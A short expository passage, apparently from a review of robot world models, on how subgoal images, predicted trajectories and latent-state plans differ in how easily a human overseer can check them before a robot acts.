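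When a robot's plan is explicit, a person can examine or replace the target before the robot moves. SuSIE, for example, generates an image of the next subgoal, which a separate controller then tries to reach. The image doesn't show the path the arm will take or what it will touch on the way, so an overseer could approve a picture of a cup on a shelf and the arm could still knock over a vase. Longer predicted trajectories show more of the path, but their errors accumulate. A plan made of latent states takes less compute to search but is harder to verify.

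The survey groups evaluation methods under predictive fidelity, task performance and simulator reliability. A model could do well on all three and still have a latent state that nobody can read. Wang and colleagues expect the most reliable robots to combine prediction and action closely and to provide some way to check that the imagined future is physically reachable. This check would catch an impossible plan, but an overseer would need a different check to catch a plan that breaks the vase, because breaking it is physically possible.
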